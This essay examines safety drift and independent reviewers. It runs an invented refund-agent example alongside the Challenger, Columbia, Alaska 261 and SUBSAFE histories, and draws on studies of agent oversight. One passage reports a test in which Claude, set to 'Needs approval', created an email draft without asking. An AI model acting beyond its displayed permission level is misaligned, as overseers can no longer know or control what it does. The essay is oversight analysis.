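# Independent technical authority and outside review as remedies for drift in AI agent programs

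## Why people who run an agent program can stop seeing its risks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a code shell or a payment system. Organizations that run agents decide how much each one may do without a person's approval, and they tend to allow more after every period without problems. That is often reasonable, but the people who decide are usually the ones who built the program and have to meet its deadlines. Spaceflight, aviation and other hazardous industries are familiar with this problem, and one of their remedies is a reviewer with no stake in the schedule. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, the investigation board asked NASA to set up an independent technical authority, a person or office responsible for the technical requirements but not for cost or schedule. A related remedy is outside review,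 in which people from outside the organization examine its work.

In an invented example, a mail-order company sets up an agent to handle refunds. At first the agent only drafts each refund, and a clerk approves it. After six weeks without a bad refund, the manager lets the agent pay anything under $50 on its own. The queue grows before the holidays, and the limit goes up to $200. The agent then gets permission to correct customer records, because mistyped addresses are holding up returns, and to send money to a new card, because some customers have lost the one they paid with. In spring the limit goes up to $500 because there has been no trouble at $200. By then the agent can change the address on an account and send $500 to a card the company has never seen, without a clerk's approval. Nobody decided to allow that combination. Each request was for one small exception and cited the agent's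 clean record, which always came from a period when the agent had fewer permissions than the request would give it.

In the example, the agent's autonomy level rose. This level defines what the agent may do without a person's approval, from only drafting to acting alone. Drift is a gradual move away from the original safety limits through steps that each looked reasonable. In *The Agentic Governance Gap* (INFORMS, 2026), Dave Chatterjee calls this pattern "autonomy creep" and criticizes companies for often widening permissions without reviewing their combined effect. His piece is an opinion column and offers no data, but his description fits the example. A rollback is an order that returns the agent to a lower level or withdraws a permission, such as permission to pay onto new cards. The agent program consists of the people, budget, software and permissions, and the program manager is answerable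 for delivering it on time and within budget.

An agent's autonomy depends on how people set it up as well as on the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can be kept at a low level of autonomy. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can by default only read files and must ask before it edits one or runs a command, but that it can take many such steps in a row without asking if a user turns on auto-approve.

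The permission level in force can also differ from the one shown on the settings page. In tests for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers set Anthropic's Claude to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking anyone, apparently because a second AI reviewer had cleared the action in the background. A draft email is harmless, but a manager who relied on the settings page would have been wrong about what the agent could do without asking.

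### How a limit moves without anyone breaking a rule

The best-known example is the loss of the shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed those joints, and engineers had known for years that gas was eroding them in flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects* (2005), describes how they came to accept this. When a flight with erosion was followed by one with less or none, they believed they had fixed the problem. They saw damage outside the accepted range as a freak event, unlikely to recur. When damage did recur, they took its regularity as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their confidence, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, when a group comes to accept departures from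 its own standards because nothing bad has followed. Managers and engineers followed the procedures and took that as proof that they had done everything possible. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was harsher on the managers, but it described the same progression from failing to recognize the joint problem, to failing to fix it, to treating it as an acceptable flight risk.

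Vaughan explains how a group gets used to a danger, and Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), explains what pushes the group toward it. People at work have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Management presses them to save money, and they prefer whatever takes less effort. Both pressures move the work away from bankruptcy and exhaustion and toward the limit of safe performance. People get little warning of this, because a well-designed system has several defences and breaching one has no immediate visible effect. (In the refund example, the clerk was one defence and the rule about the original card was another, and removing either alone did no apparent harm.) Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models* (2004), adds that the feedback is uneven. A saving shows up at once and in numbers, while the safety given up for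 it is very hard to measure. Each success then becomes the starting point for the next small departure.

Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. When the original aircraft type entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on hours, which at Alaska worked out at about 2,550 hours. No single step after 1985 added more than about 60 percent, but the interval had grown more than sevenfold since the 1960s. The interval between checks for wear grew in the same way, with the regulator's agreement, and Dekker finds that this broke no rule. Technicians did not have to record the wear they measured,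 so there was no trend for anyone to look at.

This literature works backward from accidents, so it misses cases such as an airline that doubled a maintenance interval and turned out to be right. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the slide toward the boundary in a computer simulation. That is a useful check that Rasmussen's account is consistent, but a simulation can't show how often real organizations drift into trouble. A wider limit is therefore not proof of danger. It is worrying when people can defend the latest step but nobody has evidence to support the total change.

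### Why insiders miss it

One reason is that insiders bear the immediate consequences of restricting an agent. Suppose the refund manager cuts the agent's limit back to $50. The queue returns that same week, the clerks work late and the savings in the quarterly report shrink, but no record shows the fraud that the cut prevents. Karen Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributes this conflict to time horizons, because organizations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that when safety goals conflict with an organization's mission, people will not reliably put safety first unless a safeguard requires it.

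The other reason is that the insiders' sense of normal has shifted, which would be true even if stopping had no drawbacks. Dekker points out that before 1985, an Alaska Airlines mechanic who skipped a wear check at 2,500 hours could have considered that an incident worth reporting. By 1996, the maintenance schedule itself omitted the check at that point. An incident-reporting system can't catch a change like this, because people report departures from what is normal now. Exceptions also become harder to notice as they accumulate. By Dulac and colleagues' count, the shuttle program flew with more than 3,000 waivers (formal permissions to proceed with a requirement unmet) against a list of about 4,000 critical components. They accept that nobody could have resolved every uncertainty in such a machine before flying it, but with that many waivers already in place, one more would not alarm anyone.

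Familiarity and financial dependence call for different remedies. A reviewer who has sat in the program's meetings for three years may no longer notice a risk, even with a secure salary and the freedom to object. A newcomer may see the problem on the first day but keep quiet because their budget comes from the program.

### What the data on agents show

Few studies measure how trust in agents grows. The most useful data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which tracked people as they gained experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. The paper interprets the rise as trust accumulating, but notes that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the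 setting to suit their preferences. Selection may also contribute, because people who reach 750 sessions within months of signing up are probably enthusiasts and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The same study also found evidence against the simple explanation that people just stop looking. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

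It is less clear how reassuring this is. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17 percent). Those reasons mostly concern getting the job done. A programmer can keep correcting an agent's code without asking whether the agent should have access to the customer database, and neither figure shows whether anybody ever lowers the level again. Software is also unusually easy to check, because people can run it. Anthropic's researchers say the pattern may look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In the traffic from customers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones.

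Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite from its data, that agents get less latitude than they could handle. Among its own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic may well be right, but a drifting program would show the same two trends, because both measure only how things have gone so far.

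Some designers now build this loosening of oversight into the software. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses past approvals to work out how much supervision its user wants. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95 percent of requests, the system checked in less often and relaxed its review of low-risk plans. Unlike the refund company, it kept a fixed rule that changes to security-sensitive files required a stop, no matter how many requests the user had approved.

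### Independence and power

A reviewer's ability to correct drift depends on how independent they are and what they can do about the problems they find. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not in others.

| Kind of independence | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Money | Can the program cut the reviewer's budget? |
| Reporting line | Does the reviewer's boss also answer for the deadline? |
| Career | Does the reviewer's next job depend on people in the program? |
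| Information | Can the reviewer read the logs and run tests without the program's help? |
| Fresh judgment | Has the reviewer been there long enough to share the program's idea of normal? |

Reviewers risk more by objecting when the program controls their money, reporting line or career. Even reviewers who can object safely may come to share the program's shifted sense of what is normal. Organizations usually guard against this by rotation, which means replacing a reviewer after a fixed time, before familiarity dulls their judgment. The drawback is that the new reviewer knows the system less well.

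Before the Challenger accident, NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money, personnel and authority, as Vaughan recounts, and NASA cut their numbers while it was flying more often. They could not run their own tests to check the engineers' conclusions. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before the launch about whether to fly. NASA's external safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely to follow what was happening.

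The two main accounts of the Challenger disaster disagree about what the decision makers knew. The Presidential Commission found that they did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that the contractor had first advised against launching below 53°F. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch had they known everything. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but that senior reviewers received the project's data with the project's conclusion already attached. Both accounts may be partly true, since people can know about a problem in general and still not hear about objections raised the night before a launch. But if Vaughan is even partly right, sending reviewers more reports from the program won't help much. Reviewers of an agent program would need access to the raw logs, and a dashboard built by the program team is a poor substitute.

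The reviewer's powers form a ladder, here with the refund agent as the case:

1. Advise: tell the manager that $500 looks too high.
2. Investigate: pull the payment records and try to cheat the agent with a test account, whether or not the manager likes it.
3. Publish: put the findings in front of the company's board, or the public.
4. Veto an expansion: refuse the step from $200 to $500.
5. Order a rollback: send the agent back to $50, or take away its access to customer records, while it is in daily use.

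The order is approximate, since a damning public report can do more than a veto that nobody dares to use. The difference between the top two powers, veto and rollback, matters most for drift, because a veto only works on steps that somebody submits for approval. A reviewer who has only a veto and arrives after four small exceptions has to accept them. A rollback can undo those exceptions, but it is much harder to order because it takes away something people have come to rely on. A company therefore has to decide in advance who may order one.

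The power to stop a program achieves little if the reviewers aren't independent of it. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was a formal, adversarial, four-tier process for vetting engineering risks before each launch, and it could have stopped the shuttle flights. But it relied on the project groups for its facts, and it repeatedly approved launches despite the O-ring erosion.

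## Columbia: the Board's call for a technical authority outside schedule and budget

Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal that the Board's chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, described the organizational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

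### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid oxygen at 297 degrees below zero Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at 423 below, and the foam kept ice from forming on its surface. The shuttle's designers considered loose foam dangerous because light pressure from a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield on the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The original requirements therefore ruled out shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle, and engineers built the heat shield to withstand only very slight impacts.

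No shuttle flight ever met those requirements. After Columbia's first mission, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. NASA kept flying, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA staff came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights.

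In 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near one of the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. NASA classed the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that before the next launch somebody had to solve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly by reporting that they had repaired the tiles, and their paperwork did not mention fixing the cause of the foam loss.

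Later anomalies followed a similar course. After a ramp loss in 1990, engineers poked small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape, and in the same year NASA began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do before the orbiter's next flight. In 1992, foam from the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and another closed its own by saying that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. Over the years, managers lost sight of the difference between an accepted risk, which NASA defined as a known threat that the program has decided to tolerate, and an event with no safety-of-flight issue, which it defined as posing no threat.

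A serious warning came in December 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster rocket struck the shuttle Atlantis and left 707 marks on it. One tile came off completely, and the commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if somebody had blasted it with a shotgun. He later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the second day. Fourteen years later, analysts found a large debris strike on the second day of Columbia's flight, but managers decided against an inspection.

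Vaughan had described this process in the Challenger case, and the Board used her term for it, normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers changed the foam several times and tested one set of fixes over nine flights. But they stopped when shedding returned to its usual level, which already violated the requirement. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles.

### From STS-112 to STS-107

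Because of delays, STS-107 launched after STS-112 and STS-113. On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds into STS-112, a piece of the left ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged the foam on one of the boosters. The analysts who study launch film recommended that NASA class the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as it had every earlier ramp loss it had noticed. The decision belonged to the Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of managers under Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager.

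The panel rejected the recommendation and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction by December 5. The next flight, STS-113, was scheduled to launch on November 10. The deadline then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, so the program had chosen to fly two missions before anyone explained why the foam had come off.

The Board offered two reasons for this choice. Managers had grown used to foam, and they were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004. Headquarters had sent them a screensaver that counted down to that date. A long delay to STS-113 would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and put the Node 2 date out of reach. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it, and the Board believed the workforce.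 For this particular decision, the Board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers.

On October 31, managers met for the STS-113 Flight Readiness Review. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, used two slides to present the case for flying. He argued that nobody had changed the ramp's design or the way workers made it, that the workers were experienced, and that the probability of losing foam was the same as before. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk because foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

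Smelser was wrong about the design, which NASA had changed. His other points may have been true, but they were not reasons to expect the foam to stay on. The previous flight had just lost a piece of the ramp, so an unchanged probability of foam loss was little reassurance.

The safety office at NASA Headquarters made its own estimate, a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area. It based this on 61 flights, a period that excluded three known ramp losses. It also treated the right ramp as equivalent to the left, although no one had ever seen the right one lose foam. The Board later reviewed all the usable pictures, found two losses that NASA had missed, and put the rate at about one flight in ten, compared with the one in a hundred implied by the safety office's figure.

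Several people at the review challenged the tank project, including Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who questioned its reasoning and asked for a hazard assessment. The participants agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and NASA certified the flight. The engineers made no change to the tanks for STS-113 or STS-107.

The documents for the readiness review of STS-107, Columbia's last flight, do not discuss the foam lost on STS-112. Program rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies, but in October the panel had classified the foam loss as an action rather than an anomaly, which took it off the agenda.

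On January 21, with Columbia in orbit and its wing already damaged, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, reread Smelser's slides and wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". She and Dittemore had both attended the October review, and neither had questioned the rationale there. The Board believed she was mainly worried about the next launch, STS-114, which would have to rely on the same rationale.

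### Proving danger without pictures

Analysts found the strike on film on January 17, the day after launch. No camera showed the point of impact clearly. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one had filmed only the upper side of the wing. The analysts asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the Defense Department could take from the ground or from space.

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They used Crater, a mathematical model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Earlier engineers had calibrated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the team estimated the piece of foam at around 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, but the team discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. They extrapolated from 1984 tests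 with small ice projectiles to judge that the foam had not broken through the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's front edge, though some of them were uneasy about this. Everyone on the team wanted pictures, and its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, warned a manager that without them the answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures. On January 22, Defense Department staff began to look for suitable cameras, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they had said no, but she had not asked the team analyzing the strike. According to notes the Board obtained, she said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be.

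The engineers now had to prove that Columbia was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The Board called this an inversion of the burden of proof, since in hazardous work those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report on organizational causes, the Board recalled that NASA had also required a contractor to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

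When evidence is missing, what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. If engineers must prove danger, the mission continues as planned despite a blurred film, whereas managers who must prove safety have a reason to get better pictures. The Board suggested that a single manager asking for proof that Columbia was unharmed could have made a difference. In the refund company, the equivalent would be to ask the manager to show that a $500 limit is safe, rather than require a reviewer to find fraud in logs that the program controls.

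Pictures alone would not have saved the crew. The Board examined repair and rescue scenarios that might have, but NASA would have had to know about the hole early enough to try one.

### Why the safety staff could not act

Safety staff sat on the Debris Assessment Team and the Mission Management Team but were largely silent. A safety manager at Headquarters called two colleagues about the possible request for pictures. One had heard that the strike was within past experience. The other, O'Connor, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

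The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this silence mainly to how NASA had organized and paid for safety work. Each center had its own safety office, from which programs bought services. A program's budget affected how much safety work it could buy, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programs they were supposed to check.

The lines of authority were just as tangled. At the Johnson Space Center, the head of the safety office's shuttle division was also the shuttle program's own safety manager, and he represented Headquarters at important points in the process. The Board counted four roles that crossed the center, the program and Headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a review to tell Headquarters about any safety concerns, so he had to independently assess his own work. Dittemore, the program manager, was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had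 a safety staff of one.

As before the Challenger accident, safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. They could approve what the engineers gave them or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information, so even a brave safety officer would have had little evidence to support an objection.

NASA also neglected the thousands of waivers mentioned earlier. Its Critical Items List tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most critical class, where a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, accepting the risk because it could not redesign or replace the components. More than 36 percent of those waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. During that decade, NASA had cut its workforce and handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, so the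 people and inspections behind many of the waivers had changed.

### Seventeen years of advice

Outside reviewers had been warning NASA about this weakness since 1986. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, recommended a safety office independent of the programs, with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up the office within weeks. According to the Board, however, NASA did not give it that authority, and the human spaceflight centers kept their own safety organizations, which reported to the center directors.

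Four years later, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. Safety offices at the centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. The auditors recommended central funding, but according to the Board, NASA had still not introduced it by 2003.

In 1999, after several close calls, NASA chartered the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. The team found that the program was using past success to justify greater risk and that the safety organization was not independent enough, and it described the program's culture as "too insular". Communication problems the team had identified were still there when Columbia launched.

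The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, had been more reassuring. In November 1996, it reviewed the new contract that moved much of the shuttle's work to a private company and found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The panel may have been right about what it could see, because NASA was still putting the contract into effect and the consequences took years to appear. A single favorable review, even by an independent panel, is weak evidence about an arrangement that is still changing.

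NASA also received outside analysis of the risk from debris. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. They found that a small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk, so NASA could have concentrated its protection there. Two years later, NASA wrote to them about the importance of their work, but in the Board's view the agency never made full use of it. Because the study dealt with tiles, it would not have revealed the weakness of the carbon panels.

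On the ladder of powers set out earlier, these reviewers could advise, investigate and sometimes publish, but none could veto a launch or make NASA change how it paid its safety staff. They identified the right problem more than once, but NASA was free to adopt only the advice that left the program in charge.

### What the Board asked for

The Board considered three options. NASA could revise its policies and procedures, which the Board thought useful but limited. It could ground the shuttle, which the Board did not want. Or it could take control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. The Board chose the third option, using as models two US Navy safety programs and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the Air Force.

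In recommendation R7.5-1, the Board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by Headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The recommendation listed eight powers the authority should have at a minimum, and the table compares them with the foam history.

| Power under R7.5-1 | What had happened with foam |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards | The shuttle had a requirement against shedding debris and never met it. |
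| Be the only body that grants waivers | The program that wanted to fly also decided that foam loss was acceptable. |
| Analyze trends and risks | NASA overlooked two ramp losses and underestimated the rate. |
| Own the failure analyses and hazard reports | Nobody updated the hazard report on debris after STS-112. |
| Analyze hazards across the whole system | From 2001 the program required Boeing to analyze only separate subsystems. |
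| Decide what is an anomaly | A panel of program managers overruled the film analysts on STS-112. |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The program's own reasoning carried the STS-113 review. |
| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | This concerned the shuttle's future use and had no bearing on the 2002 decision. |

The power to decide what is an anomaly would have affected the foam decision most directly. In October 2002, a technical authority could have accepted the film analysts' recommendation to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, and the tank project would then have had to explain the loss before STS-113. Reviewers would also have had to discuss it before STS-107 if it was still unresolved. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that someone had declared anomalies, so each milder classification also made the trend harder to see.

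Trend analysis and ownership of the hazard reports would have helped less directly, by giving the October review the one-in-ten rate and an updated report. System-wide analysis matters because the foam came from the tank and damaged the orbiter, and different offices managed the two. Control of the written standard would have added little, since everyone could already read it.

The power over anomalies might have helped more here than the sole right to grant waivers, though the latter sounds like the strongest power on the list. In the Board's account, managers at the STS-113 review argued about how to describe a loss they already considered tolerable, and did not ask for permission to break the debris requirement. Control of waivers, like any veto, works only when someone makes a request, so somebody independent also has to decide what counts as an exception.

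R7.5-1 also gave the authority no explicit power to direct a mission after launch. An authority that classed the January foam strike as an anomaly would have strengthened the case for taking pictures of the shuttle, but the recommendation did not explicitly let it order them.

A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, would have given the safety office at Headquarters direct command of the shuttle program's entire safety organization, with independent resources. The Rogers Commission had asked for much the same in 1986. While R7.5-1 put engineers in charge of the requirements, R7.5-2 would have made the existing staff who check compliance independent of the program's funding and managers.

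The Board also discussed a proposal from a 2002 task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, that had studied ways to contract out shuttle work. The task force wanted an independent safety body to hold one of three "keys" to the certificate of flight readiness. NASA and the operating contractor would hold the other two, so the safety body could stop any launch by withholding its key. The Board called this "not a perfect solution" and did not explain its reservation. One plausible weakness is that the safety body would decide only at the end of the process, after other people had chosen the categories and prepared the evidence. The Board nevertheless endorsed an independent function that could halt flight preparations or, as Columbia's engineers needed in January, intervene after launch when an anomaly occurred.

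Direct funding from Headquarters would protect the authority from the shuttle program but not from Headquarters itself, which had set the February 2004 date and sent out the screensaver. The Board wrote in *History As Cause* (2003), its chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, that some of the constraints on NASA came from the White House and Congress. An authority inside NASA could not remove those constraints, though it could refuse to let them decide a technical question.

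The Board put the organizational changes, including R7.5-1, among its "continuing to fly" recommendations, which were for the medium and long term. NASA could fly again before completing these changes, but it needed a detailed plan for them before the next launch. Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, stressed this requirement at the hearing recorded in the committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004). He was already concerned that NASA was advertising changes to its safety organization that did not address the problems the Board had found. NASA tried to build the authority later and went through several designs.

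### Would an independent authority have stopped the flights?

The October review gives some reason for doubt. O'Connor worked at Headquarters, outside the shuttle program, and his office signed the certificates of flight readiness and was the source of the 99 percent estimate. He questioned the tank project's reasoning, but STS-113 flew anyway. In January he left the decision about pictures to the managers. An authority that shared the general belief about foam might also have signed in good faith.

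The technical authority would probably have hired people who held that belief. Managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, a Johnson engineer whom they considered the expert on the heat shield. He expected the strike to damage a few tiles. The Board pointed out that he was not an expert on the carbon panels in the wing's edge, and nobody had made that clear at the time. The Debris Assessment Team, which had pressed for pictures, also concluded that the panels had probably held.

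Labeling a problem an anomaly did not guarantee a serious answer either. NASA had applied the label to foam for years and closed the cases on weak grounds. When something gouged a carbon panel on a flight in March 1992, managers closed that anomaly as unexplained and "most likely orbital debris", even though the safety office was still expressing concern two days before the next launch. A technical authority would have had to judge the explanations as well as assign the label.

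But not everyone shared this belief. The film analysts had wanted to treat the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly. On January 22, Ham asked whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter, and Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, answered with a capitalized "NO" and named the carbon panels among the critical areas. These people needed to be able to take their concerns to someone who had no launch date to protect and could act on them, even if that person was no wiser than the people running the program.

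An authority with its own engineers and money could also have tested the belief. Before the accident, nobody had fired a large piece of foam at a carbon panel, because the people planning the tests did not think debris of that size could hit the orbiter. The Board tested the panels during its investigation and wrote that safety experts in a strong safety culture would have had the authority to do so earlier. The authority would probably have signed if it had asked only whether anyone had shown foam to be dangerous, rather than asking for a test that showed a large piece to be safe, which the program did not have.

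R7.5-1 would have made it easier to ask for that test, since the result could not hurt the authority's budget or deadlines. It did not specify where the authority's engineers should come from or how long they should stay. The Board warned that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center could grow too close to the work they checked, but its recommendation dealt with dependence on the program for money and orders, not with familiarity.

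## Navy submarines and the Aerospace Corporation: the organizations the Board took as models

The Board used two Navy programs as models: SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, and Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the fleet's nuclear propulsion. The third model, the Aerospace Corporation, is a nonprofit that works for the Air Force. NASA was already studying SUBSAFE, and its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on the program came out less than four weeks before Columbia's last launch.

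### What SUBSAFE certifies

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation, which is that a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. In this account, spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

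Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, as long as the tests did not delay the vessel. Thresher went to sea even though 14 percent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June it created SUBSAFE. The program certifies that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that the crew can control a flood and return to the surface. Other programs cover fire, weapons, the reactor and the success of the mission. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that this narrow purpose makes the program's strictness practical, because the extra work applies only to the parts that matter for flooding and recovery.

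The Navy lists those parts for each submarine and certifies their design, material, fabrication and testing. It must keep the certification valid for as long as the submarine serves. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must record the work, and the people who authorize, perform and certify it must sign. A similar rule at the refund company would have reopened the agent's approval when somebody let it edit customer records, since that change affected who could receive money.

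### Who can stop a certificate

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved. The technical authority sets the requirements and judges any request to depart from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work for compliance and can challenge the other two.

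According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a program manager could not change a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the compliance office. Sullivan, who headed the technical authority, described this slightly differently: his office consulted the program manager and the compliance office, then made the final decision. The difference matters less because any of the three can halt certification until somebody resolves its objection. The compliance office could therefore still block a submarine's certificate if it thought a waiver granted by the technical authority was dangerous.

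All three offices belong to the same Navy command, and the compliance office sits in the directorate whose head certifies submarines after major maintenance. They are independent mainly because they do not work for the program manager and can say no. Leveson writes that this works only with support from top leadership. When program managers complain that the requirements will make them miss their goals, the requirements stand.

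### How the audits work

A certification audit takes place when a shipyard finishes building a submarine or completes a major overhaul:

1. The shipyard checks its own work and collects the records.
2. The Navy's local supervising office reviews them and makes its own statement of compliance.
3. A team led from headquarters examines a planned sample of the records and the installed equipment.
4. The team documents each deficiency and works with the shipyard to understand it.
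5. The program manager presents the results to a senior official, with the technical authority and compliance office present and in agreement. The official also hears dissenting opinions before approving sea trials.
6. After the trials, the Navy conducts another review before it allows unrestricted operation.

According to Leveson, a typical audit team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 percent of them from SUBSAFE facilities around the country and the rest from headquarters. The auditors from the facilities know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take what they learn back to their own shipyards. But they belong to the community they are checking, and their own workplaces will face audits too, which could make them lenient.

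The rules on evidence limit that leniency. SUBSAFE auditors accept only "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify, such as the record of a pressure test. If nobody recorded a weld, the Navy has no basis for certifying it, even if the welder did it perfectly. Auditors don't accept estimates of probability, because people usually can't verify them, so they would have rejected NASA's 99 percent estimate that the foam would stay on.

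A submarine that fails certification has to wait until the shipyard resolves the deficiencies. The Navy can also operate a submarine without full certification, but it limits the vessel's depth and maneuvers until SUBSAFE has verified it (House Science Committee, 2003). This resembles a rollback, since the submarine keeps working with less freedom. This restriction is easier to order than a complete stop because the fleet can still use the vessel.

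The Navy also conducts functional audits, which examine an organization rather than a submarine. Auditors review the organization's procedures and watch people at work, and they audit headquarters every two years. According to Leveson, the Navy added these audits only after 1986, when it realized it had grown complacent and had been checking individual ships too loosely.

Sullivan told Congress how the Navy discovered that SUBSAFE had drifted. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole program, and in 1985 it made the compliance office independent. Audits then found discrepancies, and parts covered by SUBSAFE had a number of failures. A group of senior experts investigated and found that people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, which Sullivan blamed on complacency "fostered by past success". The Navy lost no certified submarine during the two decades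 in which this drift occurred. The three-office arrangement that the Board admired, with its independent compliance office, was partly a response to the drift, so it can't explain the good record of the first 22 years.

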